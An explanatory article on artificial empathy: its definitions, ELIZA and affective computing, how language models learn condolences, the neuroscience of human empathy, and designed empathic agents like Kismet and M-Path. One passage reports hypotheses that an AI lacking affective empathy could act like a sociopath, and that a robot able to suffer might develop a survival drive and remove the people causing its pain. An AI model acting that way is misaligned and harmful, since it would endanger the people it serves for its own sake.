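# Artificial Empathy: How Machines Are Given Human-like Empathy, and Whether It Serves People

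## What is artificial empathy, and why build it?

Artificial empathy, which some researchers call computational empathy, is the capacity built into a machine to recognise a person's emotional state and respond to it as an empathic person would. The machine may be a robot with a moving face, an animated character on a screen or a text-only chatbot, and the definition leaves open whether it feels anything. The field borrows its ideas from psychology and neuroscience, but the people who study empathy have never agreed on what the word means. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, found forty-three definitions in the research literature and did not claim that their list was complete.

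### Kinds of empathy

Suppose a dog owner tells friends that the dog died this morning after fourteen years together. One friend replies that the house must feel horribly quiet. Another writes that she burst into tears at the news and has been sad ever since. A third asks whether the owner has eaten anything and offers to come round after work. In everyday speech, all three replies are empathic, but psychologists have different names for the responses that produce them.

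The remark about the quiet house shows cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person feels or thinks, without necessarily sharing it. The remark can be wrong, because if the dog had been in pain for months, the owner may mostly feel relief.

The friend in tears reports affective empathy (sometimes called "emotional empathy" or "experience sharing"), which means sharing another person's emotion while knowing that the other person is its source. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, defines it strictly by four conditions: the observer is in an emotional state; that state resembles the other person's; it was caused by observing or imagining the other person's state; and the observer knows that this is the cause. The last condition is the self-other distinction, the ability to distinguish one's own state from the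 state one attributes to someone else.

Without that distinction, there is only emotional contagion, in which one creature automatically catches another's emotion without knowing where it came from. A toddler who starts crying because someone else is crying has probably caught that person's distress. *Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) gives an example from animal research. A mouse that has watched another mouse receive electric shocks while a tone plays later freezes when it hears the tone, though it has never been shocked itself.

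The offer to come round expresses empathic concern, which means caring about another person's welfare and being moved to help. Other authors call this compassion, motivational empathy or sympathy. People use "sympathy" and "empathy" interchangeably in everyday English, but researchers mostly distinguish sympathy, feeling *for* someone, from empathy, feeling *with* them. *What is Sympathy?* (Malbois, 2022) illustrates the difference with a friend who is about to go wingsuit flying. Empathising with her means feeling some of her thrill, while sympathising may mean worrying about her because wingsuit flying looks so dangerous.

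With the dog the difference is harder to see, since everyone is sad. Malbois's solution is to ask for whose sake a person feels the emotion, which philosophers call its focus. A sympathetic friend is sad because the death is a loss for the owner. Someone who is sad about the death only because it cancels the weekend dog walk is sad for their own sake, which isn't sympathy. On this view, sympathy leads to offers of help because whoever feels it already wants the other person to be well. Shared sadness doesn't include that wish and can even get in the way of helping. Singer describes an "empathic distress" in which the self-other distinction blurs, the other's suffering becomes the observer's own burden, and the observer wants to withdraw. Concern also doesn't require shared feeling. Decety and Moriguchi (2007), in *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, note that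 sympathy often follows from empathy but can also come from taking the other's perspective.

The words of a reply alone are not enough to tell which of these states produced it. People sign condolence cards for colleagues they barely know, and a con artist can write a moving letter. This uncertainty is present in every exchange with a machine, whereas between people it is only an occasional worry.

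### What counts as artificial empathy

*Modeling Empathy* (Yalçın and DiPaola, 2019) defines computational empathy as a computer system's ability to understand and respond to people's thoughts, feelings and emotions. This definition is functional, requiring only that the system detect these states and respond to them. A chatbot that answers a message about a dog's death with a well-judged condolence meets the definition, whatever happens inside the chatbot.

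A stronger definition also requires the machine to have a state that matches the person's. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) favour the functional definition for building useful systems, but they note that it omits a central part of human empathy, in which the observer's feeling is congruent with the other person's. Work on both older systems that follow hand-written rules and today's language models addresses how a machine expresses empathy, not how it could have a matching state. Under Singer's four conditions, a system with no emotional state of its own has at most cognitive empathy. Researchers also disagree about what would count as a matching state. Some roboticists work with internal quantities, such as a battery level, that another's distress could push out of balance, while some philosophers would accept only felt experience.

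Marketing researchers use the term much more broadly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why businesses need to gain better insights from customers’ photos* (2022) describes a study by Shasha Lu and four co-authors, who count any model that predicts or infers a person's internal state as artificial empathy. Such a model might predict a viewer's reaction to an advertisement or infer a caller's mood from their voice. One of their commercial examples is Affectiva, which infers viewers' emotions from their faces as they watch trailers and advertisements, and whose clients include more than 1,400 brands. Their definition even includes guessing how trustworthy someone is from the shape of their face.

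This definition doesn't require the machine to reply to the person or benefit them. Software would qualify if it inferred from a user's posts that they were grieving and sold that information to an advertiser. The definition does identify a real component of empathy, since every empathic machine needs a way to infer what a person feels. But calling inference alone "empathy" leaves out the part of the word's meaning that most people care about.

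### Why people want to build it

Yalçın and DiPaola list education, medical assistants, psychotherapy, companions and games as areas where a machine would do its job better if it could read and respond to emotion. A tutoring program that detects frustration, for example, can go back a step instead of setting the next problem. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) summarises another argument for artificial empathy, which is that human empathy is limited and people give more of it to loved ones than to strangers, while a machine could offer support without tiring. The paper also cites surveys from 2025 in which 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI as a conversation partner and a third of people in the UK had used it for emotional support. These figures show that there is demand, but not whether people benefit.

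**Artificial empathy could keep machines from harming people.** Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued in *Science Robotics* that existing work on artificial empathy builds only the cognitive part and the outward performance, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. Their worry is modelled on human psychopaths, who can often tell quite well what others feel but aren't restrained by it. They propose an AI that is itself vulnerable. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist and co-author, thinks an empathic AI has to plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself" (quoted in Crable, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*). In 2019 he and Kingson Man had outlined how this might work. Engineers would give the machine internal variables that represent its own health and a drive to keep them balanced, and undesired actions would upset the balance.

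Simulations offer some support for the idea. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, found that simple simulated agents helped a partner only when the partner's distress affected their own condition, not when they merely observed the partner's state. These agents are much simpler than a hospital robot, and the proposal has at least two weak points.

AI without empathy is sometimes compared to a psychopath. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) distinguishes the two: findings on psychopathy show that a human brain can represent feelings accurately without responding to them, but a language model has no emotional machinery to be blunted. A psychopath also has desires of his own, which other people's pain fails to restrain. An AI's lack of empathy doesn't show whether it has anything comparable to those desires.

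The other weak point is that a machine could share a person's pain without caring about the person. Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot able to suffer might acquire something like a survival instinct and try to remove the sources of its pain, possibly including the people who came to it for comfort. They also ask whether making such a robot would amount to inflicting pain on it. Singer's account of empathic distress suggests a milder version of the same failure, in which the machine withdraws from the person. So vulnerability could be at most part of the remedy. The machine would also have to care about the person for the person's sake, and nobody has shown that making it vulnerable would lead it to do so.

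One reason to build artificial empathy is to test theories of human empathy. For example, one theory might be that children first catch other people's emotions and later learn to tell them apart from their own. To build a robot that does the same, an engineer has to specify what it senses, what it stores and what changes when it learns, which quickly exposes gaps in the theory. Asada calls his version of this approach affective developmental robotics. Researchers propose a computational model based on findings from neuroscience and psychology, simulate the parts that real robots can't manage (such as a growing body), check the result against humans, animals and robots, and then revise the model. He also wants to use robots in psychological experiments, because a robot can repeat exactly the same behaviour for every participant. Success with this method shows only that a mechanism could produce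 the behaviour, and infants may do it some other way.

These aims require different machines. A tutor or a medical assistant may need only the functional kind of empathy, provided its replies help people. Damasio's project can succeed only if the machine has states that guide what it does. Asada cares more about how a robot develops empathy than how well it performs, so he would learn little from a robot that comforted people well but learned to do so in a way no child could.

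### From ELIZA to affective computing

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that let a person type sentences to a computer and get typed answers. It was the first program that people confided in, though it was not meant to comfort them. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and gave priority to those with a higher rank. Each keyword came with templates for cutting a sentence into parts and rules for reassembling them. For "It seems that you hate me", one template was (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. This template splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), replaces the 3 with the third part, so the program can answer "What makes you think I hate you" without any information about hate.

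In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a user reports being depressed much of the time, and ELIZA prints "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". This apparent sympathy is another template. ELIZA also turns "my boyfriend made me come here" into "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The same pattern would have turned the news about the dog into "YOUR DOG DIED THIS MORNING AFTER FOURTEEN YEARS TOGETHER". The published exchange was close to real output. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, recovered from Weizenbaum's archives and run with the 1966 script, reproduced the dialogue except in two places.

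Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. The patient's own assumptions sustain the feeling of being heard, and Weizenbaum called them "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret one another, and that its fame as a chatbot hid this purpose. That fame is understandable, since people wanted privacy to talk to it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. So there was evidence from the beginning that people can feel understood by a machine that understands nothing,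 and any later claim that a system has empathy because users feel heard must account for that evidence.

ELIZA had no model of emotion. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab, made emotion a research programme of its own with a 1995 technical report and a 1997 book, both called *Affective Computing*. She defined the term as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. She based her case partly on Damasio's patients with frontal lobe damage, who reasoned well on tests but felt little and made disastrous decisions. She argued that if emotion supports good judgement in people, computers need to recognise and express emotions, and perhaps in some sense have them, to be intelligent and deal naturally with people. Recognition became the most active area of the programme. According to *The compassion illusion*, current systems measure small facial movements,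 stress in the voice, variation in heart rate and the sentiment of a text.

Social robots and animated characters followed from the late 1990s, among them Kismet, a robot head that responded to a person's tone with its own face and voice. Their designers mostly started from a psychological theory and specified which emotion the system should display in response to the one it perceived. Lim and Yalçin write that language models instead learn empathic dialogue from huge amounts of human text, which makes them fluent but loses the control and theoretical grounding that the designed systems had. Language models also brought artificial empathy into everyday use, through general assistants such as ChatGPT and through companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user.

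### How a language model learns to offer condolences

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on text from books, websites and other sources, split into pieces about the size of a word or part of one. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that came next in the text. Over trillions of pieces, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how people react to events, because all of these help predict what someone will write. To produce text, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far and repeats.

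At this stage the model only continues text. Given the sentence about the dog, it might produce a condolence, but it might just as well continue in the owner's voice with a paragraph about the vet. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further. They show it example conversations in which an assistant answers well and adjust the numbers to make such answers more likely. Then they have the model write several answers to the same message, have people or another model judge which are better, and adjust the numbers to make those more likely. Some developers also describe the character they want the assistant to have and train the model to fit that description.

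When an assistant tells a grieving dog owner that fourteen years is a long time and the house must feel empty, the reply draws on many letters, forum threads and novels in which one person answers another's loss, and on judges who preferred kind answers to curt ones. Nobody wrote a rule for responding to a dog's death, so nobody can look it up the way Weizenbaum could look up a rule in ELIZA's script.

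## How does empathy work in people?

To learn how empathy works, researchers have watched animals and children, scanned brains, and tested patients with brain damage. They disagree mainly about whether understanding and caring about others grow out of a single automatic response, or whether empathy consists of several abilities that can work or fail separately.

### The perception-action model

Suppose a woman sees a friend shut his finger in a car door. She winces and pulls back her own hand before she has time to think. In 2002, the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed that the mechanism behind this wince is at the core of all empathy. They called their theory the perception-action model, and de Waal developed it further in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008).

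The process begins with attention, because someone looking at their phone won't wince. Once the woman attends to her friend's state, her brain activates its own representations of similar states. A representation here is a pattern of neural activity that reliably occurs in response to something, and her own past injuries have helped shape the ones for crushed fingers. The same patterns prepare her body to deal with pain, so activating them tenses her hand and may change her heart rate. All this happens automatically, without effort, but she may still be able to control it. Nurses, for example, learn to suppress the outward signs.

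This account fits the well-known tendency of people and animals to respond more strongly to those who resemble them or are close to them, and to misfortunes they have been through themselves. In each case the observer has a closer match among their own representations. Even if the friend only describes the accident on the phone, memory and imagination can activate the same representations.

De Waal cites experiments in which people's facial muscles responded to pictures of facial expressions shown too briefly to see consciously. This supports the claim that the response is automatic, but it doesn't show that people shared the emotion in the picture.

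Preston and de Waal use "empathy" for everything that works this way, from newborns crying because another newborn is crying to carefully planned acts of help. Under Singer's four conditions, the newborns would show only contagion. De Waal chose the broad definition because he thinks definitions centred on perspective-taking separate empathy from its evolutionary origins.

### The Russian doll

De Waal pictures the forms of empathy as a Russian doll, with simple mechanisms at the core and more complex ones around them. The innermost doll is emotional contagion. When a punished infant rhesus monkey keeps screaming, other infants may embrace it or pile on top of it. De Waal thinks they do this to calm themselves, because the screaming has upset them too.

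The next layer is concern, which adds some appraisal of the other's situation. His best-documented example is consolation among chimpanzees, in which a bystander goes to the loser of a fight and puts an arm around it. Across hundreds of observations, bystanders touched victims more often than aggressors, and victims of serious attacks more often than victims of mild ones. This pattern would be harder to explain if the bystanders were only reacting to the commotion.

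Perspective-taking forms the outer layer, and it typically produces help that fits the other's particular need. At Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, a chimpanzee called Krom spent more than ten minutes trying to get a tyre with water in it that hung behind several heavier ones. After she gave up, Jakie, a seven-year-old chimpanzee she had looked after when he was younger, removed the heavier tyres one by one and carried the one with water to her, keeping it upright so that the water stayed in. De Waal admits that such anecdotes allow other interpretations. This one is good evidence that Jakie understood what Krom wanted, but it doesn't show that he shared her frustration.

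De Waal's theory, however, needs the outer layers of empathy (concern and perspective-taking) to stay connected to the core (the perception-action mechanism). He claims that the core motivates these layers, not that it explains them by itself. Without emotional engagement, he writes, taking another's perspective "could just as easily lead to torture as to helping".

Anti-anxiety medication suppresses both consolation and spontaneous help in mammals, according to a later summary by de Waal and Preston quoted in Bownds (2017). This offers some experimental support for the idea that mammals help partly because they catch others' distress, since calming them makes them less helpful. The support would be weaker if the drugs also made the animals less responsive in general.

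Evidence also supports the order of the layers. Apes console one another, but observers using the same methods found no consolation in monkeys. Macaque mothers don't even comfort their own young after a fight. Apes also recognise themselves in mirrors, and monkeys mostly don't. In children, mirror recognition and more advanced empathy appear together, even after researchers control for age. De Waal takes this to mean that advanced empathy requires a clearer sense of self, which lets an observer attribute a feeling to the individual who has it. But dogs and cats in one study tried to comfort family members who pretended to cry, though neither species is known to recognise itself in a mirror. De Waal allows that the sense of self may come in degrees.

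### Separate parts instead of layers

The neuroscientists Jean Decety and Philip Jackson accept that people understand others' emotions partly with the neural machinery that produces their own. But in a 2004 paper and again in *A Social-Neuroscience Perspective on Empathy*, they describe these shared representations as only one component of empathy. They consider it equally necessary for people to monitor and regulate what goes on in their own minds, so that they don't confuse themselves with the other person.

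In de Waal's Russian doll model, the distinction between self and other gets sharper with each layer. Decety and Jackson treat it as a separate component, which could fail even when emotional sharing works well. The woman at the car door might share her friend's pain so fully that she has to sit down, and he ends up looking after her. Her problem would be too little regulation, and more sharing would make it worse.

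The right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, is one candidate for the neural basis of the self-other distinction. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* describes it as a central node for cognitive empathy and reports that disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes people less sensitive to others' intentions when making moral judgments. This finding shows that the area contributes to reasoning about other minds, but it is less direct evidence that the area separates a person's own feelings from someone else's.

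Animal experiments illustrate why regulation matters. In the early 1960s, the psychologist George Rice found that rats would press a bar to lower a distressed rat hanging in a harness. When the other rat received electric shocks instead, the observers didn't press the bar that would have stopped the shocks. They retreated to the farthest corner and crouched there. The usual interpretation is that the shocks upset them too much to help. So distress caught from another animal may prompt helping up to a point and then prevent it.

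### Does another person's pain hurt?

*Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), by Tania Singer and colleagues, used brain scans to test whether observers understand someone else's pain through their own representations of pain. According to HealthDay, sixteen women lay in the scanner one at a time while their partners sat beside it. Both members of each couple had electrodes on the right hand that could deliver a painful or a harmless stimulus, and a signal showed the woman when her partner was receiving pain.

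Several brain areas, including the anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, became active both when the woman was in pain and when her partner was. Researchers associate these two regions with how unpleasant pain is, and women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires showed stronger responses in them. Other areas, including the sensorimotor cortex, responded only to the woman's own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the emotional side of another person's pain but not the physical sensation.

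In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Feeling Others' Pain* (2013), Singer recalled that some people had predicted she would find an "empty brain". Many later studies built on the experiment. In *The Anatomy of Suffering*, Zaki, Wager and colleagues (2016) reproduce a meta-analysis of 32 studies that found the same kind of overlap. They add that watching pain sometimes also activates sensory areas, and that responses in the insula and cingulate predict how willing people are to make a sacrifice to reduce someone else's pain.

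Overlapping activity doesn't prove a shared feeling, though. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method in these studies, measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain a huge number of neurons. The scanner would show the same active spot even if one group of cells in a voxel responded to a person's own pain and a neighbouring group responded to other people's. The two regions also respond to many things that don't hurt. As Zaki and colleagues point out, they become active when something arouses people or captures their attention, and a partner's electric shock does both.

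To learn more, researchers analysed patterns of activity across many voxels. A computer program learns which pattern goes with a feeling such as strong pain, and the researchers then check whether the same pattern appears when the person watches someone else in pain. The results conflict. *Felt and seen pain evoke the same local patterns of cortical activity* (2011), a study of 28 women, found matching patterns within the insula and cingulate. Krishnan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016). One of their patterns distinguished high from low levels of a person's own pain with 100% accuracy in people whose data the program hadn't seen, and another did the same for observed pain. But each pattern did no better than chance at predicting the other kind of pain.

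Neither result settles the matter. The matching patterns found in 2011 might reflect arousal common to both experiences. Krishnan's pattern for a person's own pain captures whatever best tracks the intensity of a physical stimulus, and two experiences could differ in that respect but still be unpleasant in the same way. *The Anatomy of Suffering*, whose five authors include Singer and Tor Wager, one of Krishnan's co-authors, proposes asking which ingredients empathic pain shares with physical pain, rather than whether it is real pain. An experimenter would take a brain pattern that responds to both and test it on other experiences, such as disgusting pictures, losing money and difficult sums. A pattern that also responds to sums probably reflects arousal. One that responds only to physical pain, observed pain and the threat of pain would be much better evidence that observers share something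 specific to pain. *Can the Neural Representation of Physical Pain Predict Empathy for Pain in Others?* later applied Krishnan's two patterns to three more datasets and still described the question as unresolved.

Some experiments use placebos to change the brain's response instead of only recording it. Zaki and colleagues cite experiments in which a fake painkiller weakened people's brain responses to *other* people's pain. This suggests that feeling pain and seeing others in pain share a mechanism. But placebos also reduce stress and anxiety, so the shared mechanism could again be something more general than pain.

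People with congenital insensitivity to pain, who have never felt pain, are a natural test of whether empathy requires having had the same experience. According to *Walking a fine line*, their anterior insula and cingulate cortex are still active when they see others hurt. Zaki and colleagues describe their responses as blunted. Having felt pain may therefore make it easier to respond to someone else's, but it may not be necessary. People with the condition have still felt fear, grief and other unpleasant states, and may be drawing on those.

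### Mirror neurons

In 1992, researchers discovered neurons in macaques that fire both when a monkey performs an action, such as grasping food, and when it watches someone else perform it. These mirror neurons seemed to link self and other in single cells. A popular theory soon held that people understand one another in the same way, by simulating what they see.

Carr, Iacoboni and colleagues (2003), in *Neural mechanisms of empathy in humans*, extended the idea to emotion. They scanned people as they imitated or only watched emotional facial expressions, and found that both engaged largely the same brain areas. They proposed that regions representing actions send information through the insula to the limbic system, a set of deeper structures involved in emotion. On this account, someone who sees a sad face prepares to make one, and this preparation helps produce the feeling of sadness.

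The cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok, who wrote *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014), is the best-known critic. He points out that people understand many actions they can't perform, and that patients who can't speak fluently because of brain damage can often still understand speech. If understanding an action required simulating it, those patients should understand much less than they do. Mirror neurons might instead reflect learned associations between seeing and doing, which help a monkey choose its own next action. The brain scans of people imitating faces don't refute this because, as in the pain studies, overlapping activity can't show what single cells do.

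De Waal cites mirror neurons as evidence that fits the perception-action model, but the model could be correct without them. It requires only that perceiving a state and being in it use some of the same representations, which could be spread across many cells, none of which would have to be a mirror neuron.

### When one part fails

Brain scans show which areas are active during empathy, but studies of people with brain damage are better at showing which areas it depends on. In 2009, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues reported that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, had trouble with cognitive empathy. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, farther out to the side, had trouble with affective empathy and with recognising emotions.

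Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, and it suggests that each ability can survive damage to the other. The first group alone would not show this, because cognitive empathy might simply be the harder task, which any brain damage would impair first. The second group rules out that explanation because it shows the reverse pattern. The finding is a problem for a strict version of the Russian doll, in which damage to the core should always impair the outer layers. De Waal could reply that perspective-taking without emotion is the cold kind he warned about, or that children need contagion to develop abilities that adults can later use without it.

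The dissociation is also less clear than it looks. *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* describes other lesion studies from Shamay-Tsoory's group, in which ventromedial patients had difficulty with tasks such as grasping the feeling behind an ironic remark. It takes these results as support for the view that the ventromedial area is necessary for affective empathy but not for cognitive empathy, which reverses the labels. Part of the disagreement is about terms, because working out what someone feels means reasoning about an emotion, and researchers can classify that as either kind of empathy. But part of it is about how the damage affects patients. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such patients also show weaker bodily arousal when they look at pictures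 of people in pain. It also cites an experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game in which they divided money. Healthy participants gave more to a partner they thought was suffering, but the ventromedial patients didn't.

Scheffer and colleagues wondered whether these patients were unable to empathise or just didn't want to. They tested 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. In each of 40 trials, participants chose between two decks of cards before seeing a photograph of a child refugee. Choosing one deck meant focusing on the child's feelings, and choosing the other meant describing the child's appearance. The researchers had predicted that the ventromedial patients would avoid the feelings deck, but these patients chose it 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the other patients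 and 37% for the healthy group. This suggests that a person can be willing to empathise and still be bad at it. However, the groups were small and the photographs were of strangers, so the experiment can't rule out a lack of motivation in everyday life.

Psychopathy seems to present the opposite problem, in which people understand others' emotions but respond to them weakly. In 2005 the neuroscientist James Blair used this combination as evidence that empathy isn't a single system. *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* describes the same profile in psychopathy, with impaired affective and intact cognitive empathy, and the reverse in autism. Brain scans fit Blair's view to some extent. Scheffer and colleagues cite numerous fMRI studies in which people with psychopathic or callous traits had reduced activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they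 saw fearful faces or other emotional stimuli.

But "blunted" may be the wrong word for the empathy of at least some people with psychopathy. Scheffer and colleagues also describe research in which psychopathic offenders showed little empathy spontaneously but did empathise when the experimenters encouraged them to. Psychopathy would then be partly a lack of motivation to share another person's distress, which differs from being unable to share it, even if the effect on victims is the same.

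The worry that a machine with only cognitive empathy would be dangerous comes from this evidence. In people, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that understanding others doesn't reliably lead to caring about them.

### From sharing to helping

Sharing another's distress doesn't reliably lead to caring either. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys could pull a chain that gave them food but also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most came to prefer a second chain that gave less food and no shock, and one monkey pulled neither chain for twelve days. De Waal leaves open whether they cared about the other monkey or only wanted to end their own distress. The monkeys had no way to leave, so both motives would have led to the same behaviour.

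The psychologist Daniel Batson found a way to separate the two motives. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, participants watched a young woman called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks and react badly to them. The participants then had the chance to take her place. The researchers told some that they could leave soon if they refused, and others that they would have to keep watching. They also made some participants feel more concern for Elaine, for instance by describing her values and interests as similar to the participant's own.

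Batson reasoned that someone who mainly wants to stop feeling bad will leave if that is easier than helping, but someone who wants Elaine to be all right has to help. As he predicted, participants with little concern for Elaine tended to leave when they could, and to help when they would otherwise have had to keep watching. Those with more concern mostly offered to take her place whether or not they could leave.

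Critics looked for selfish motives that Batson's design had missed. Concerned participants might have expected to feel guilty after leaving, so leaving wouldn't have ended their discomfort. Batson ran further experiments to rule out such explanations. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people feel concern mostly for those they feel a sense of oneness with, so helping them is partly a way of helping oneself. Researchers still dispute whether anyone is ever purely altruistic, but the dispute doesn't change the finding that concern keeps people helping when they have an easy way out, while personal distress often doesn't.

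Singer later studied training and found that the two states affect the brain differently. In the 2013 interview, she said that training people to empathise with suffering increased their negative emotions. Training in compassion, her word for concern, produced feelings of warmth and more activity in brain networks associated with affiliation and reward. She thinks nurses and doctors could protect themselves from burnout by learning to turn empathy into compassion.

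### Who gets empathy

The perception-action model describes an automatic response, but people don't respond to everyone alike. Frédérique de Vignemont and Singer argued in 2006 that this is because the brain also appraises the situation, including how the observer is related to the person, whether the emotion seems justified and what else the observer is attending to. This appraisal could happen early and prevent an empathic response, or it could happen later and change a response that has already begun. The woman at the car door may feel nothing if she thinks her friend is joking, and her wince may fade when she sees that he has only caught his glove.

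In the same year, Singer's group showed that empathy can depend on whether the other person has behaved fairly. Volunteers played a game for money with two people, one who played fairly and one who didn't, and then had their brains scanned while both people received pain. Men showed a much weaker empathic response to the unfair player. Reward areas of their brains were also active, more strongly in those who wanted revenge. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society interview, Singer stresses that thinking of someone as unfair, or as an outsider, can block empathy in anyone, not only in psychopaths.

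People also avoid empathy when it takes effort. In a second task, Scheffer and colleagues let participants choose between reporting their own reaction to a picture and imagining someone else's. All three groups chose to imagine the other person's reaction only about a third of the time, well below the half expected if they had no preference.

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom concludes that affective empathy is a poor moral guide. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. A single child with a name and a photograph can attract more donations than a famine. Bloom also draws on another experiment by Batson, in which participants heard about a terminally ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who had imagined her feelings were more likely to move her ahead of other children, including some who might have needed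 the treatment more. Bloom supports concern for others, as long as people use reason to direct it.

*The Effect of High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* contrasts Bloom's view with that of Jamil Zaki, who regards empathy as a moral force that can motivate people to help. Bloom is right that empathy is biased, as the perception-action model predicts. But this bias doesn't show that people would help more without empathy, and the offenders who empathised on request suggest that its reach isn't fixed. Bloom also has to explain what would motivate people to act once they have used reason to decide whom to help. His answer is concern, and Batson's evidence that concern can motivate people supports him. It is less certain whether most people can feel concern for a stranger without first sharing some of the stranger's distress.

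### What a builder could take from this

An engineer who wanted to copy human empathy could be confident about some requirements from this research. The machine would have to attend to a person and pick up signs of their state. To do more than catch an emotion, it would also have to work out what caused that state and distinguish it from any state of its own. The theories suggest different designs. De Waal's Russian doll model suggests starting with contagion and letting the self-other distinction develop from it, which is roughly what Asada wants his robots to do. Decety and Jackson's account suggests separate mechanisms for sharing an emotion, tracking whose it is and limiting its strength.

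The most disputed requirement for empathy is feeling something of what the other person feels. Psychopathy and the effects of anti-anxiety drugs suggest that without this shared feeling, understanding won't reliably lead to help. People who have never felt pain still respond to it in others, which suggests that the two feelings needn't match closely. But every human subject in this research has had feelings of some kind, so the experiments can't show what happens in a system that has none.

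Concern needs a separate test, which could be based on Batson's experiment. His participants could leave the room. An engineer could similarly let the machine turn off its microphone when a person is in distress, and see whether it keeps helping.

It is also unclear whether a builder could copy human empathy without its bias. In the perception-action model, similarity and familiarity strengthen empathy because observers understand others through their own experience. A machine that worked the same way would probably favour some people too, unless its designers corrected for this. A hospital assistant, for example, might give less comfort to patients who were unlike it, which few people would want. Bloom would leave out the sharing of feelings and build only concern and reasoning, but this would work only if concern doesn't depend on that sharing.

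## How do designed models of empathy work in robots and virtual characters?

Before language models, engineers who wanted a machine to show empathy had to decide what it should detect, what it should infer, and which expression or sentence it should respond with. Most of these machines were robots with movable faces or animated characters on a screen, both of which researchers call embodied agents.

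Kismet, the robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the 1990s, inspired much of this work. It had movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips. Its software measured the pitch and energy of a voice and sorted what it heard into approval, prohibition, attention, comfort or neutral speech, categories that suit the way adults talk to infants. It didn't understand words, so if someone had told it that their dog had died, it would have responded only to their tone. Kismet was in one emotional state at a time, such as interest or sadness, and showed it through its face, its posture and babbling in a fitting tone. Breazeal believed that Kismet wasn't conscious and had no feelings.

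### Perception, control and expression

Later systems added speech recognition. M-Path, developed by Özge Nilay Yalçın and Steve DiPaola at Simon Fraser University in Canada, is an animated human-like character that people talk to as if on a video call. It has separate modules for perception, control and expression.

Yalçin, Abukhodair and DiPaola (2020) describe in *Empathic AI Painter* how perception worked in a version they demonstrated at a conference. The user holds down a button while talking to a webcam and microphone. A neural network classifies the user's facial expression as sadness, joy, anger or one of a few other emotions. Google's speech recogniser turns the speech into text, and another program rates the text as positive, neutral or negative. Other versions also analyse the tone of voice.

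Suppose the dog owner tells M-Path, "My dog died this morning after fourteen years together", and manages a small smile at the end. The perception module might report 60% sadness and 30% joy from the face, low energy from the voice and a negative rating for the words. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all the others about the dog owner in what follows.)

The controller selects from these signals depending on whether the character is listening, thinking, speaking or waiting. While listening, the character nods whenever the owner pauses, and its face responds to the owner's. Yalçın and DiPaola built two mechanisms for this facial response, mimicry and affect matching (*Evaluating Levels of Emotional Contagion with an Embodied Conversational Agent*, 2019).

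In mimicry, the software breaks the owner's expression down into action units, which are standard codes for facial movements, and applies the same movements to the character with the same strength and speed. Yalçın and DiPaola had to leave out three mouth movements so that the character wouldn't copy the owner's lips during speech. Because mimicry doesn't record which emotion the owner was showing, M-Path can only give a neutral reply such as "I understand" when the owner stops talking.

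In affect matching, the software first assigns the owner's expression to an emotion category, such as sadness, and then shows that emotion on the character's face. The part of the program that chooses sentences can use the category too, so M-Path can reply "I am sorry to hear that" to a sad story or "That is really frustrating" to an angry one. The expression module then synchronises the character's speech with its lips, face, head and gestures.

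Both mechanisms imitate the automatic core of the perception-action model. In *Modeling Empathy*, Yalçın and DiPaola propose two further layers, which roughly follow de Waal's Russian doll model. A regulating layer adjusts the response to the agent's mood, personality and relationship with the person. A cognitive layer above it appraises the situation and takes the person's perspective. M-Path can match the owner's sadness without any information about the dog, but the cognitive layer needs to represent what happened and why it matters to the owner.

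### Appraising the dog's death

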